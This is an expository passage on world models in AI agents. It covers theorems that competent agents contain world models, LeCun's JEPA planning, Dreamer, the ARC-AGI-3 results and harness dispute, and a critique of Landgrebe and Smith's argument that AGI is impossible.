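where ρ is the smallest chance that a nearly optimal policy reaches the lift on schedule, t and u are the arrival times in the two buildings, and Δ is the cost of a wrong turn there. For example, suppose the robot is sure to arrive at step 10, a wrong turn costs 1 point, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1. The difference is then at least 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an observer who saw only the robot's memory could tell the buildings apart at least 89 per cent of the time.

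### Why a competent agent must contain a world model

Most of the agents in this account are trained without a model, meaning that training adjusts a policy or a value estimate directly and doesn't require the agent to predict what an action will do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of long goals must have learned a world model, however it was trained. This result bears on critics' argument that model-free training can produce reactions but no planning, since planning requires a world model.

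The proof extracts the model by asking the agent to choose between goals. Suppose a robot has to push a door that opens 70 per cent of the time. The experimenter offers it two ways to succeed. It can flash its light and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or it can sound its horn and then have the door open more than k times. The robot's first action shows which result it treats as more likely. A competent robot sounds the horn when k is below about 70 and flashes the light when k is above that. The experimenter can therefore work out the door's probability from where the robot switches, without looking inside the network. Repeating this for every state and action gives the whole model.

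The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules do not change, and the agent can observe its state fully.
- The environment is communicating, so the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent's policy is deterministic. For every goal with up to n successive subgoals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

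If P is the true probability of a transition, the extracted estimate is then wrong by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 when n is 51 and 0.024 when n is 1,001. Even an agent that usually fails (δ = 0.9) must have a model accurate to within 0.07 if it maintains that performance on goals with 1,001 subgoals. An agent that pursues only goals one step away doesn't need such a model, because it has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely.

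No real agent is likely to meet the third condition for every long goal. Richens and colleagues tested an agent that violates it, using a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length they tried, the agent failed completely on some goals, which makes the error bound meaningless. The model they extracted was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

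*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that observe only part of their state and, if δ is below one half, to agents that act partly at random. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent that chooses its actions only from the current state and goal will fall below any fixed standard of success on some sufficiently long goal. They therefore test one transition at a time instead of requiring competence everywhere. With n = 50 and δ = 0.05, the error on a transition with a probability of 0.5 is at most about 0.025, compared with 0.10 under the original bound. However, their procedure certifies a transition by comparing the agent's estimate with the true probability, so it only works when that probability is already known.

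These results refute one argument against model-free training by showing that an agent that reaches long and varied goals must have the information needed for planning. They do not prove that model-free training will ever produce such an agent, or that the agent uses the information to plan. For example, a huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the theorem without doing any planning. Richens and colleagues see the result as a reason to build explicit models, because an agent that must learn a model anyway may as well learn and use it directly.

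A model of one environment may not be enough when the environment changes. Suppose a warning light and a motor always turn off in the same step. A robot that can predict this can reach any goal that depends on the light or the motor. If an engineer then disconnects the light, the robot needs to know whether the light was controlling the motor or only indicating its state, which it can't work out from its predictions. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

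### LeCun's case for prediction and planning

Yann LeCun argues that errors multiply when a model generates text token by token. His objection to current methods also rests on how much an agent can learn from different kinds of data. In slides for a colloquium, LeCun (2022) estimates that rewards provide a few bits only occasionally, a human label provides between 10 and 10,000 bits, and predicting the next frames of a video provides millions. He therefore wants machines to learn mostly by predicting what they observe, with reinforcement learning as a small addition.

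Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes LeCun's proposed architecture with six modules. One module estimates the state of the world, another predicts future states, and a third computes a cost that measures how bad a state is for the agent. An actor module searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. The agent therefore predicts the consequences of its actions before it acts, which a policy that maps each state directly to an action does not have to do.

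*World model* is a loose term. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use it for video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict what an action will do. LeCun's version is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract description of the next state and leaves out unpredictable detail, such as how each leaf on a tree moves.

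*FF-JEPA* (2026) sets out how such a model plans. An encoder turns the current camera image into a list of numbers z₁, and an image of the goal into another list z_g. A predictor P takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The planner then looks for the actions a₁, …, a_H that minimise

‖z_g − P(z₁, a₁, …, a_H)‖²

where P is applied H times in a row. In practice the planner tries many random sequences, keeps the best, and tries new ones close to them. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) explains that the agent usually repeats this search as it goes along, so it can correct its course from what it observes.

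Long horizons are difficult for both parts of the method. Each prediction starts from the previous one, so errors compound, as they can in generated text. The search also grows quickly, since 5 possible actions per step give about 10 million sequences of 10 steps and about 10⁷⁰ sequences of 100 steps.

*H-JEPA* (2026) addresses both problems by training several predictors at different timescales. A high-level predictor uses long time steps and tracks only slowly changing features, such as which room the robot is in, while a low-level one handles individual movements. This hierarchy outperformed single-level planning with a fraction of the computation. It resembles the division into subgoals and short-range actions that helped offline reinforcement learning with long puzzles.

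### What learned world models have achieved

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) is the best-known test of LeCun's approach on real robots. It first trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video without information about actions, then on less than 62 hours of robot video, from which the model learned to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. Given a picture of the desired result, the model could pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories, with no further training there.

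This is good evidence that passive video can replace most of the trial and error, but weaker evidence about long horizons, because moving an object takes few decisions. The search is also slow. According to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), the robot needs about 16 seconds to plan each action, so planning a task with 100 actions would take 27 minutes. A comparable planner that predicts whole images needs about 4 minutes per action, or almost 7 hours for the same task. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* describes the planning results of earlier JEPA models as promising but limited.

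The agents that complete the longest tasks use a different design. Dreamer learns a world model and then trains a policy by reinforcement learning on imagined runs inside it. The trained policy can act without searching. The 2023 version still had to play Minecraft to collect its data. Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned only from recordings and was the first agent to obtain diamonds that way. It clearly outperformed OpenAI's earlier offline agent while using a hundredth of the data. It also outperformed agents that imitated the recorded players, so training on imagined runs improved on imitation alone. These results show that the agent can succeed at least some of the time, but it may still fail in most worlds.

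Dreamer supports LeCun's view that agents should learn mainly from prediction rather than reward. When researchers blocked different learning signals in the 2023 version, they found that it relied mainly on predicting its observations and less on rewards. In Dreamer 4, the world model's learned features were also a better starting point for imitation than those of a pretrained language model.

These methods all use gradient descent. JEPA models learn by minimising a prediction error, with an extra term or procedure that stops the encoder from giving every image the same description, which would make prediction trivial. Dreamer trains both its world model and its policy by gradient descent. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable so that gradients can pass through the whole system, according to a blog summary of his proposal, *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022). He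 disagrees with mainstream reinforcement learning about what the network should predict and whether the agent should search before it acts.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a test published in March 2026, measures how well an agent learns an environment whose rules it has to discover. In each of its 135 turn-based games, the player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People with no preparation solved all the games.

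The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the score is

(human actions / agent's actions)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure at launch came from the second-best of ten first-time players. An agent that needs 100 actions where this player needed 10 gets 1 per cent, so trying everything is a poor strategy. Thinking between actions costs nothing.

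The best model scored 0.37 per cent in the first report. In April, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, gave a best score of 0.50 per cent in a revised paper. Six months after the launch, a model scored above 60 per cent.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Developer's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
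| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two columns are disputed. ARC Prize tests every company's models with the same standard harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that this harness put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage. As The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI turned on one setting that keeps the reasoning and another, called compaction, that summarises old material instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

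François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. He rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use, as long as the developer reports them along with the cost. The distinction matters because a harness can supply knowledge that the model lacks. In an earlier experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness designed by hand for one game, and scored 97.1 per cent on that game and 0 on an unfamiliar one.

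ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that under the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent depending on how much it reasoned. With OpenAI's settings, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every level of reasoning. Those runs also cost less, with the best score costing about $19,000, compared with $26,000 under the standard harness. The theorem of Yamin and colleagues suggests why the settings matter so much. A player who has to discover the rules during the game must remember them, and the standard harness removes much of that memory after each move.

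TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. The standard score of 62.7 is the right one for comparing models, but the 99.9 is also relevant to whether a trained system can learn an unfamiliar game within a run, because the harness settings contain no knowledge of the games.

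Astra also learned quickly, using fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels with OpenAI's settings. It wrote down objects, rules and plans in a compact notation of its own. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a route-finder for a maze game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. LeCun calls for this kind of explicit modelling and planning, but Astra built its model while playing and wrote it in text and code.

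The games may be more familiar to recent models than they were to models in March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that developers could study the format after its release and train on similar puzzles. Claude Opus 5 improved much less on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. The same doubt applies to Astra, since it came out even later. Training on many similar games is a legitimate way to learn how to explore, but a high score is then evidence about new games of a familiar type.

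ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. The games have fixed goals and are deterministic, unlike most real work. Because the same action in the same situation always has the same result, one observation is enough to learn a rule, whereas a robot might have to take a route hundreds of times to discover a 1 per cent risk.

### From practice with resets to a single attempt

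A robot arm in a laboratory can usually try again if it drops an object, and a Minecraft agent that dies starts another episode. The plan at ARC-AGI-3's launch was to allow agents up to five times as many attempts as a person. Strong results in these settings therefore don't show how the same agents would perform if one mistake left them no further attempts.

The skill of learning within a run can even be harmful in environments where mistakes cannot be undone. An agent discovers the rules of an unfamiliar game by pressing buttons to see what they do. If resets undid its mistakes throughout training, it has had no reason to learn caution, and it may test an unlabelled switch in a chemical plant the same way.

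A direct test would train agents with resets, place each one in an environment it has not seen, and count only its first life. The test would need many agents, because if 300 all survive, the risk of a fatal mistake could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the risk is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 lives without a death. Even a 0.1 per cent risk is high for an agent that faces it on every job. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks is too small to detect differences of this size, whatever its average score.

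The theorems about world models do not guarantee that a capable agent has learned about fatal dangers. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can always get back to any state, which excludes traps. Their proof also depends on repeating a transition many times, which is impossible if the transition is fatal. Even for dangers that an agent can survive, the error bound is loose when the danger is rare. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the bound allows an agent with δ = 0.1 on goals of up to 1,001 subgoals an error of 0.0015. This is larger than the probability itself, so a highly competent agent could still treat the danger as impossible.

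Lu and colleagues point out that success on the web often depends on one decisive step, such as submitting an order. A guarantee for that step alone would be valuable, because it often cannot be undone. But their method makes the same assumption about reachable states, so it does not apply where the step leads into a trap.

An explicit world model does have an advantage in principle. A robot can predict that driving off the loading dock would destroy it, and reject the plan without trying it. Dreamer 4 and *V-JEPA 2* both learned mainly from recordings, so a model could learn about such dangers from other people's accidents. The recordings would have to include those accidents or something similar, and the model would have to represent risk. The original JEPA predictor gives a single future for each action. For a route with a 1 per cent chance of destruction, that future will probably be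 a safe arrival. *From Generation to Simulation* describes a version that predicts a range of outcomes, but supports it only with theory and toy experiments.

Searching for the best plan also tends to find the model's mistakes. Suppose the predictor misclassifies one in every 1,000 dangerous plans as a safe shortcut. A planner that examines 10,000 dangerous plans will find about ten of these false shortcuts, and it is likely to choose one because they look better than the safe plans. In a game, the agent would observe the error and plan again, but on the loading dock it would need to distrust the prediction before acting.

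Trainers can encourage caution in unfamiliar environments by varying the training environments, ending all further reward after a fatal mistake, and placing warnings that an attentive agent could notice. Gradient descent would then favour agents that look for warnings before they experiment, as it favoured the robot that read the sign in the lobby. Whether their caution transfers depends on how closely the warnings in the new environment resemble the ones they learned to recognise.

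## The argument that machines cannot learn complex non-ergodic systems

No amount of varied training would make a machine generally competent in the real world, according to Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is mathematically impossible. By AGI they mean a machine that is at least as intelligent as people, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as they do. In simplified form, the argument has four premises:

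1. The only way to engineer such a machine is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

The conclusion covers every kind of software, including kinds that nobody has invented yet, so a different architecture or an alternative to gradient descent would not help. Landgrebe and Smith deny that a machine could ever match the general cognitive performance of a crow. Smith says in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus.

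### Seven properties of complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour engineers can predict from equations. A nuclear reactor is a logic system, in their view, until it gets out of control. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, a review for the philosophy journal *Dialectica*, lists the seven properties that they ascribe to complex systems:

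| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | Elements come and go, and new kinds of element or interaction can appear |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different elements play different roles, as proteins do in a cell, and the roles can change |
| Force overlay | Several of the basic physical forces act at once |
| Non-ergodic phase space | Averages over the system's possible states do not predict its path |
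| Drivenness | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium |
| Context-dependence | The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps changing |
| Chaos | Small differences at the start can lead to large ones later |

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) illustrate ergodicity with a bottle of water. If the water is at rest and in equilibrium, a molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so an average over the bottle describes where any one molecule spends its time. If someone heats or shakes the bottle, the average no longer describes this. In a living thing or a society, the phase space (the set of all states the system could be in) also changes as new elements appear. Their use of "non-ergodic" therefore combines misleading averages with changing dynamics.

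Landgrebe and Smith told their critics that any one of the seven properties is enough to make a system complex. By that standard, a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) is complex because its motion is chaotic. Yet physicists know its equations and can simulate how such pendulums typically move, even though they cannot predict a real one's exact position for long.

Non-ergodicity doesn't rule out a mathematical model either. In Landgrebe and Smith's own example, the coin-toss game, a short formula gives the long-run growth. They reply that this simple game does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its recurring patterns. Their argument therefore depends on how few patterns minds and societies contain, which can't be inferred from non-ergodicity alone.

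### From changing systems to missing data

The argument reaches machine learning through the way trainers measure error. Training adjusts a model f to reduce its average error on n examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the correct output, and ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from yᵢ. This average is a good estimate of the error on future cases only if those cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour keeps producing situations outside any earlier distribution, so a low training error does not guarantee a low error later. They describe the source of these situations as a "constantly changing, evasive distribution", in a passage quoted by *Your Book Review* (2023), a reader's review on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

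This step treats non-ergodicity and a change of distribution as the same thing. Suppose a factory builds robots that permanently pull to the left or to the right, half of each kind. The process is non-ergodic, because no robot's behavior over time resembles the average over all robots. A trainer who samples many robots still has a representative sample, and can train a policy that first checks which way its robot pulls. Conversely, the seasons repeat forever, but a robot trained only in summer will not have learned to handle winter. The harm to the learner comes from a difference between training and use, which can occur with or without ergodicity.

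Landgrebe and Smith also told their critics that nobody could collect the data to train a model for conversation, because after a few exchanges a conversation has more possible courses than the galaxy has stars. But a learner doesn't need an example of every case if the cases share a pattern. A child learns to add any two 20-digit numbers from a few hundred exercises, though there are about 10⁴⁰ such pairs.

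The argument is strongest for systems with only one history to learn from. A trainer can simulate ten thousand falls down a staircase but can't rerun the past century with different wars and inventions to see how societies respond. A model trained on that one history isn't guaranteed to handle a new kind of crisis. Theoretical results on irreversible mistakes and unpredictable change also support this limit, but it doesn't show that such a model is certain to fail.

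### What they conclude about reinforcement learning

Landgrebe and Smith accept that reinforcement learning can outperform people in confined settings with complete rules. Their example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose success they attribute partly to the game's "low-dimensional phase space". Go nevertheless allows about 10¹⁷² board arrangements, including illegal ones, because each of its 361 points can be empty, black or white. More important for training, the rules never change and the program can play as many complete games as its developers have the resources to run.

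Their other objection is that DeepMind's engineers set up the problem for the program, which could not have found such problems by itself. This is less true of later agents, since in ARC-AGI-3 a model has to discover both the rules and the goal. But people still designed the games, and the rules stay fixed during play.

Landgrebe and Smith also define intelligence in a way that largely excludes reinforcement learning. They take their definition from the philosopher Max Scheler, who held that an organism behaves intelligently when it responds suitably to a new situation, suddenly and without trial and error. Neither an agent nor a person who solves an unfamiliar game by experimenting meets this definition. An agent that responds correctly the first time might meet it, even if its training involved millions of failures. Landgrebe and Smith trace animal intelligence to billions of years of evolution,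 which also proceeds by trial and error.

### What they conclude about language models

ChatGPT appeared within months of the first edition, but Landgrebe and Smith told their critics that it had changed nothing. They regard a language model as a very long equation that computes the most likely continuation of a text without understanding it. In their view, it is still narrow AI, with a large repertoire limited to the contents of its training data.

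Landgrebe and Smith keep the same core argument in the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) and apply it explicitly to language models. They also argue that no training data could ever exist for practical intelligence, the largely unconscious know-how that guides much of human behaviour. *V-JEPA 2* is evidence against the strongest form of this claim, because the model learned some practical skill in controlling robot arms from video and a little robot data. However, picking up objects is only a small part of human know-how.

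In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argue against using benchmark scores as evidence of general ability. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems taken from real projects. OpenAI found signs that models had seen some solutions in training, which would make their scores too high. It also found flaws in 59.4 per cent of 138 problems that a strong model had often failed, including tests that rejected correct answers. Landgrebe and Smith emphasise the possibility of inflated scores, but tests that reject correct answers make scores too low.

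Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, which uses code that is not publicly available. Leading models solved about 23 per cent of its problems at its release, compared with more than 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledge that the newer problems are also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap. They also grant that a faulty benchmark cannot prove that models lack the ability.

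### Whether competence requires a complete model

Rapaport (2023) challenges the book's third premise in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. He distinguishes the claim that no known mathematics can model complex systems from the claim that no mathematics ever could. He argues that the book's evidence supports at most the first claim, but its conclusion needs the second.

Landgrebe and Smith compare their result with the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved this impossible by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that some program can do it. Rapaport finds no such derivation in the book. It surveys existing methods and relies on the judgement of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that a mathematical breakthrough will not come.

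Landgrebe and Smith answer that mathematics can describe only regularities, and that this limit almost certainly has biological roots in human mathematical ability. This strengthens Rapaport's objection, because a limit of human biology is an empirical matter and not a theorem like Turing's result. Gradient descent also finds functions with billions of parameters that no person could write down. Landgrebe and Smith extend the limit to such functions, but they do not prove that training can't find what people can't formulate.

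Rapaport also objects that a machine may not need a complete model. People drive without one and sometimes crash, so a useful standard for a self-driving car is whether it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Landgrebe and Smith ask for the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides, which no human driver offers. They deny that their argument depends on perfection, and say that people cannot model even a foraging parrot's intelligence at any level of exactness.

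Feedback can let an agent act well with a poor model. Suppose a ship's forecast of a storm's position is wrong by 1 kilometre today, and the error doubles every day. After ten days the forecast is off by 1,024 kilometres and is useless. If the captain measures the position again every morning, with the same 1-kilometre error, the forecast in use is never off by more than 2 kilometres. The captain can avoid the storm without being able to predict its path ten days ahead. This works only if the ship can still change course, so an irreversible decision requires a better forecast.

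Richens and colleagues proved that competent agents must contain a world model. Their theorem does not support the premise, because the model only has to approximate probabilities, not predict one path exactly.

The second premise is also doubtful. In a reply to their critics, Landgrebe and Smith say that engineers can build a device to meet given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. They also say in that reply that machines need a testing scheme, though not necessarily a mathematical one, and that no mathematical model exists for the friction that slows a car's tyres. If engineers can develop tyres by testing them, developers can in principle do the same with a trained network. As with tyres, the tests would not guarantee the network's behaviour in untested conditions.

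Simon also distinguishes copying a particular system from producing another of the same type. Forecasters may be unable to predict exactly where a given hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate hurricanes that behave like real ones. Similarly, it may be impossible to copy a particular person's brain, but AGI only requires a system with human-level intelligence. Simon doubts that a healthy brain is as chaotic as the argument assumes.

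### Whether the argument rules out human competence

People also have limited experience of a changing world, so the argument seems to apply to them too. Simon argues that if coping with storms or stock markets requires complete and accurate models of them, people do not cope. If rough models are enough, the lack of a complete model doesn't show that a machine must fail. He notes that computer models are arguably the best tools people have for hurricanes.

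Landgrebe and Smith agree that this version of the argument is flawed but deny that it is theirs. They say people do not cope by computing models. In their view, the brain is itself a complex system, which evolved among others and can respond suitably to a new situation without preparation. They hold that a computer remains a logic system whatever program it runs, so its output can only resemble some of what a complex system does.

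This answer explains why human competence is possible but not why it should require a complex system. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which partly emulates the weather. The comparison also suggests how useful a partial emulation can be. Although a simulated storm produces no rain, a computer's correct answer to a sum is as good as a person's. If competence consists in choosing suitable actions, a machine may need to resemble the mind only in the respects relevant to that choice.

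Simon also questions whether computers lack the properties in the list. Gradient descent can get stuck in different places depending on where it starts, so training is non-ergodic, and it can be close to chaotic. Simple rules such as those of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, also produce complicated behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such programs only mimic complex systems. Even if Simon is right, the objection removes one reason to think AGI is impossible but does not show that it is possible, because chaotic training does not by itself make a network intelligent.

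Some people argue that a computer could simulate the brain because the brain obeys physical laws. Landgrebe and Smith answer that nobody could measure the starting state of the brain's roughly 10²⁶ particles, which is a good reason to doubt this approach. They add that an exact simulation would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system and could not forecast an open environment. But people can't forecast an open environment either, and an exact simulation of a competent person would be just as competent if it responded as that person would.

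Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, accepts the impossibility argument but disputes the book's title. He argues that machines could still come to rule in a looser sense if people rely on them until their own skills decay, a danger that does not depend on whether AGI is possible. One of his examples is a passenger ship that ran aground after its crew trusted a faulty satellite navigation system for thirty hours.

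### The predictions and the record

Some of the claims are specific enough to compare with results up to late 2026.

| Claim | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| AI will not surpass human intelligence by 2025 | No system was better than people across the board by then | Correct |
| Machine-learned models cannot cope with human dialogue outside narrow contexts | Language models converse usefully on a vast range of subjects | Failed on an ordinary reading |
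| Models cannot cope with sequences absent from their training data | Models write new programs and solve unfamiliar games | Failed as stated |
| AI-written software needs careful review | Agents complete longer tasks, but their work is often below a professional standard | Stands |
| No machine can look after young children in a playground | Success at software and games does not test this | Stands so far |
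| No machine will match a crow's general cognitive performance | No agreed test exists | Untestable at present |
| AGI will never exist | No date would be late enough to confirm it | Cannot be confirmed |

Landgrebe and Smith first made the claim about dialogue in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), though they allowed that machines might master conversation in highly restricted contexts. In their 2022 book, they wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data for a network that responds appropriately to any conversation as a whole. A year later, Rapaport observed that ChatGPT arguably responded this way, though he agreed that it did not understand what it produced.

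Landgrebe and Smith can defend the prediction by requiring more of a conversation, such as meeting a person's deeper psychological needs. This defence creates a problem for them, because they also hold that mastery of language is necessary and sufficient for AGI. Machines have come much closer to mastery than Landgrebe and Smith expected, if mastery means responding well. But if it requires consciousness or real understanding, we cannot determine from records of conversations whether a machine has it.

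Some narrower claims about language are easier to test. Fjelland repeats their example of the pause before a reply. The right length depends on whether the speakers are at a memorial dinner or a cocktail party and on what they know about each other. Researchers could test whether machines time these pauses well by having people judge recorded conversations without telling them which speaker is a machine. Fjelland's own prediction that chatbots will always be unreliable has held so far, but it can't be confirmed because it covers all future chatbots.

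The claim about unfamiliar sequences is false if taken literally. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words, so almost any long request contains a sequence that was not in the training data. The claim is more interesting when applied to new kinds of problem. Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail tests that use new, hidden material developers cannot optimise for. They cite a 2025 paper on the limits of reasoning models as evidence, but do not discuss ARC-AGI-3, where scores rose steeply within six months.

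That rise counts against the prediction but does not refute it, because the later models may have trained on similar games. A stricter test would keep both the games and their format secret and change the rules during play. It would also need human players for comparison, since a low machine score would support Landgrebe and Smith only if people did clearly better.
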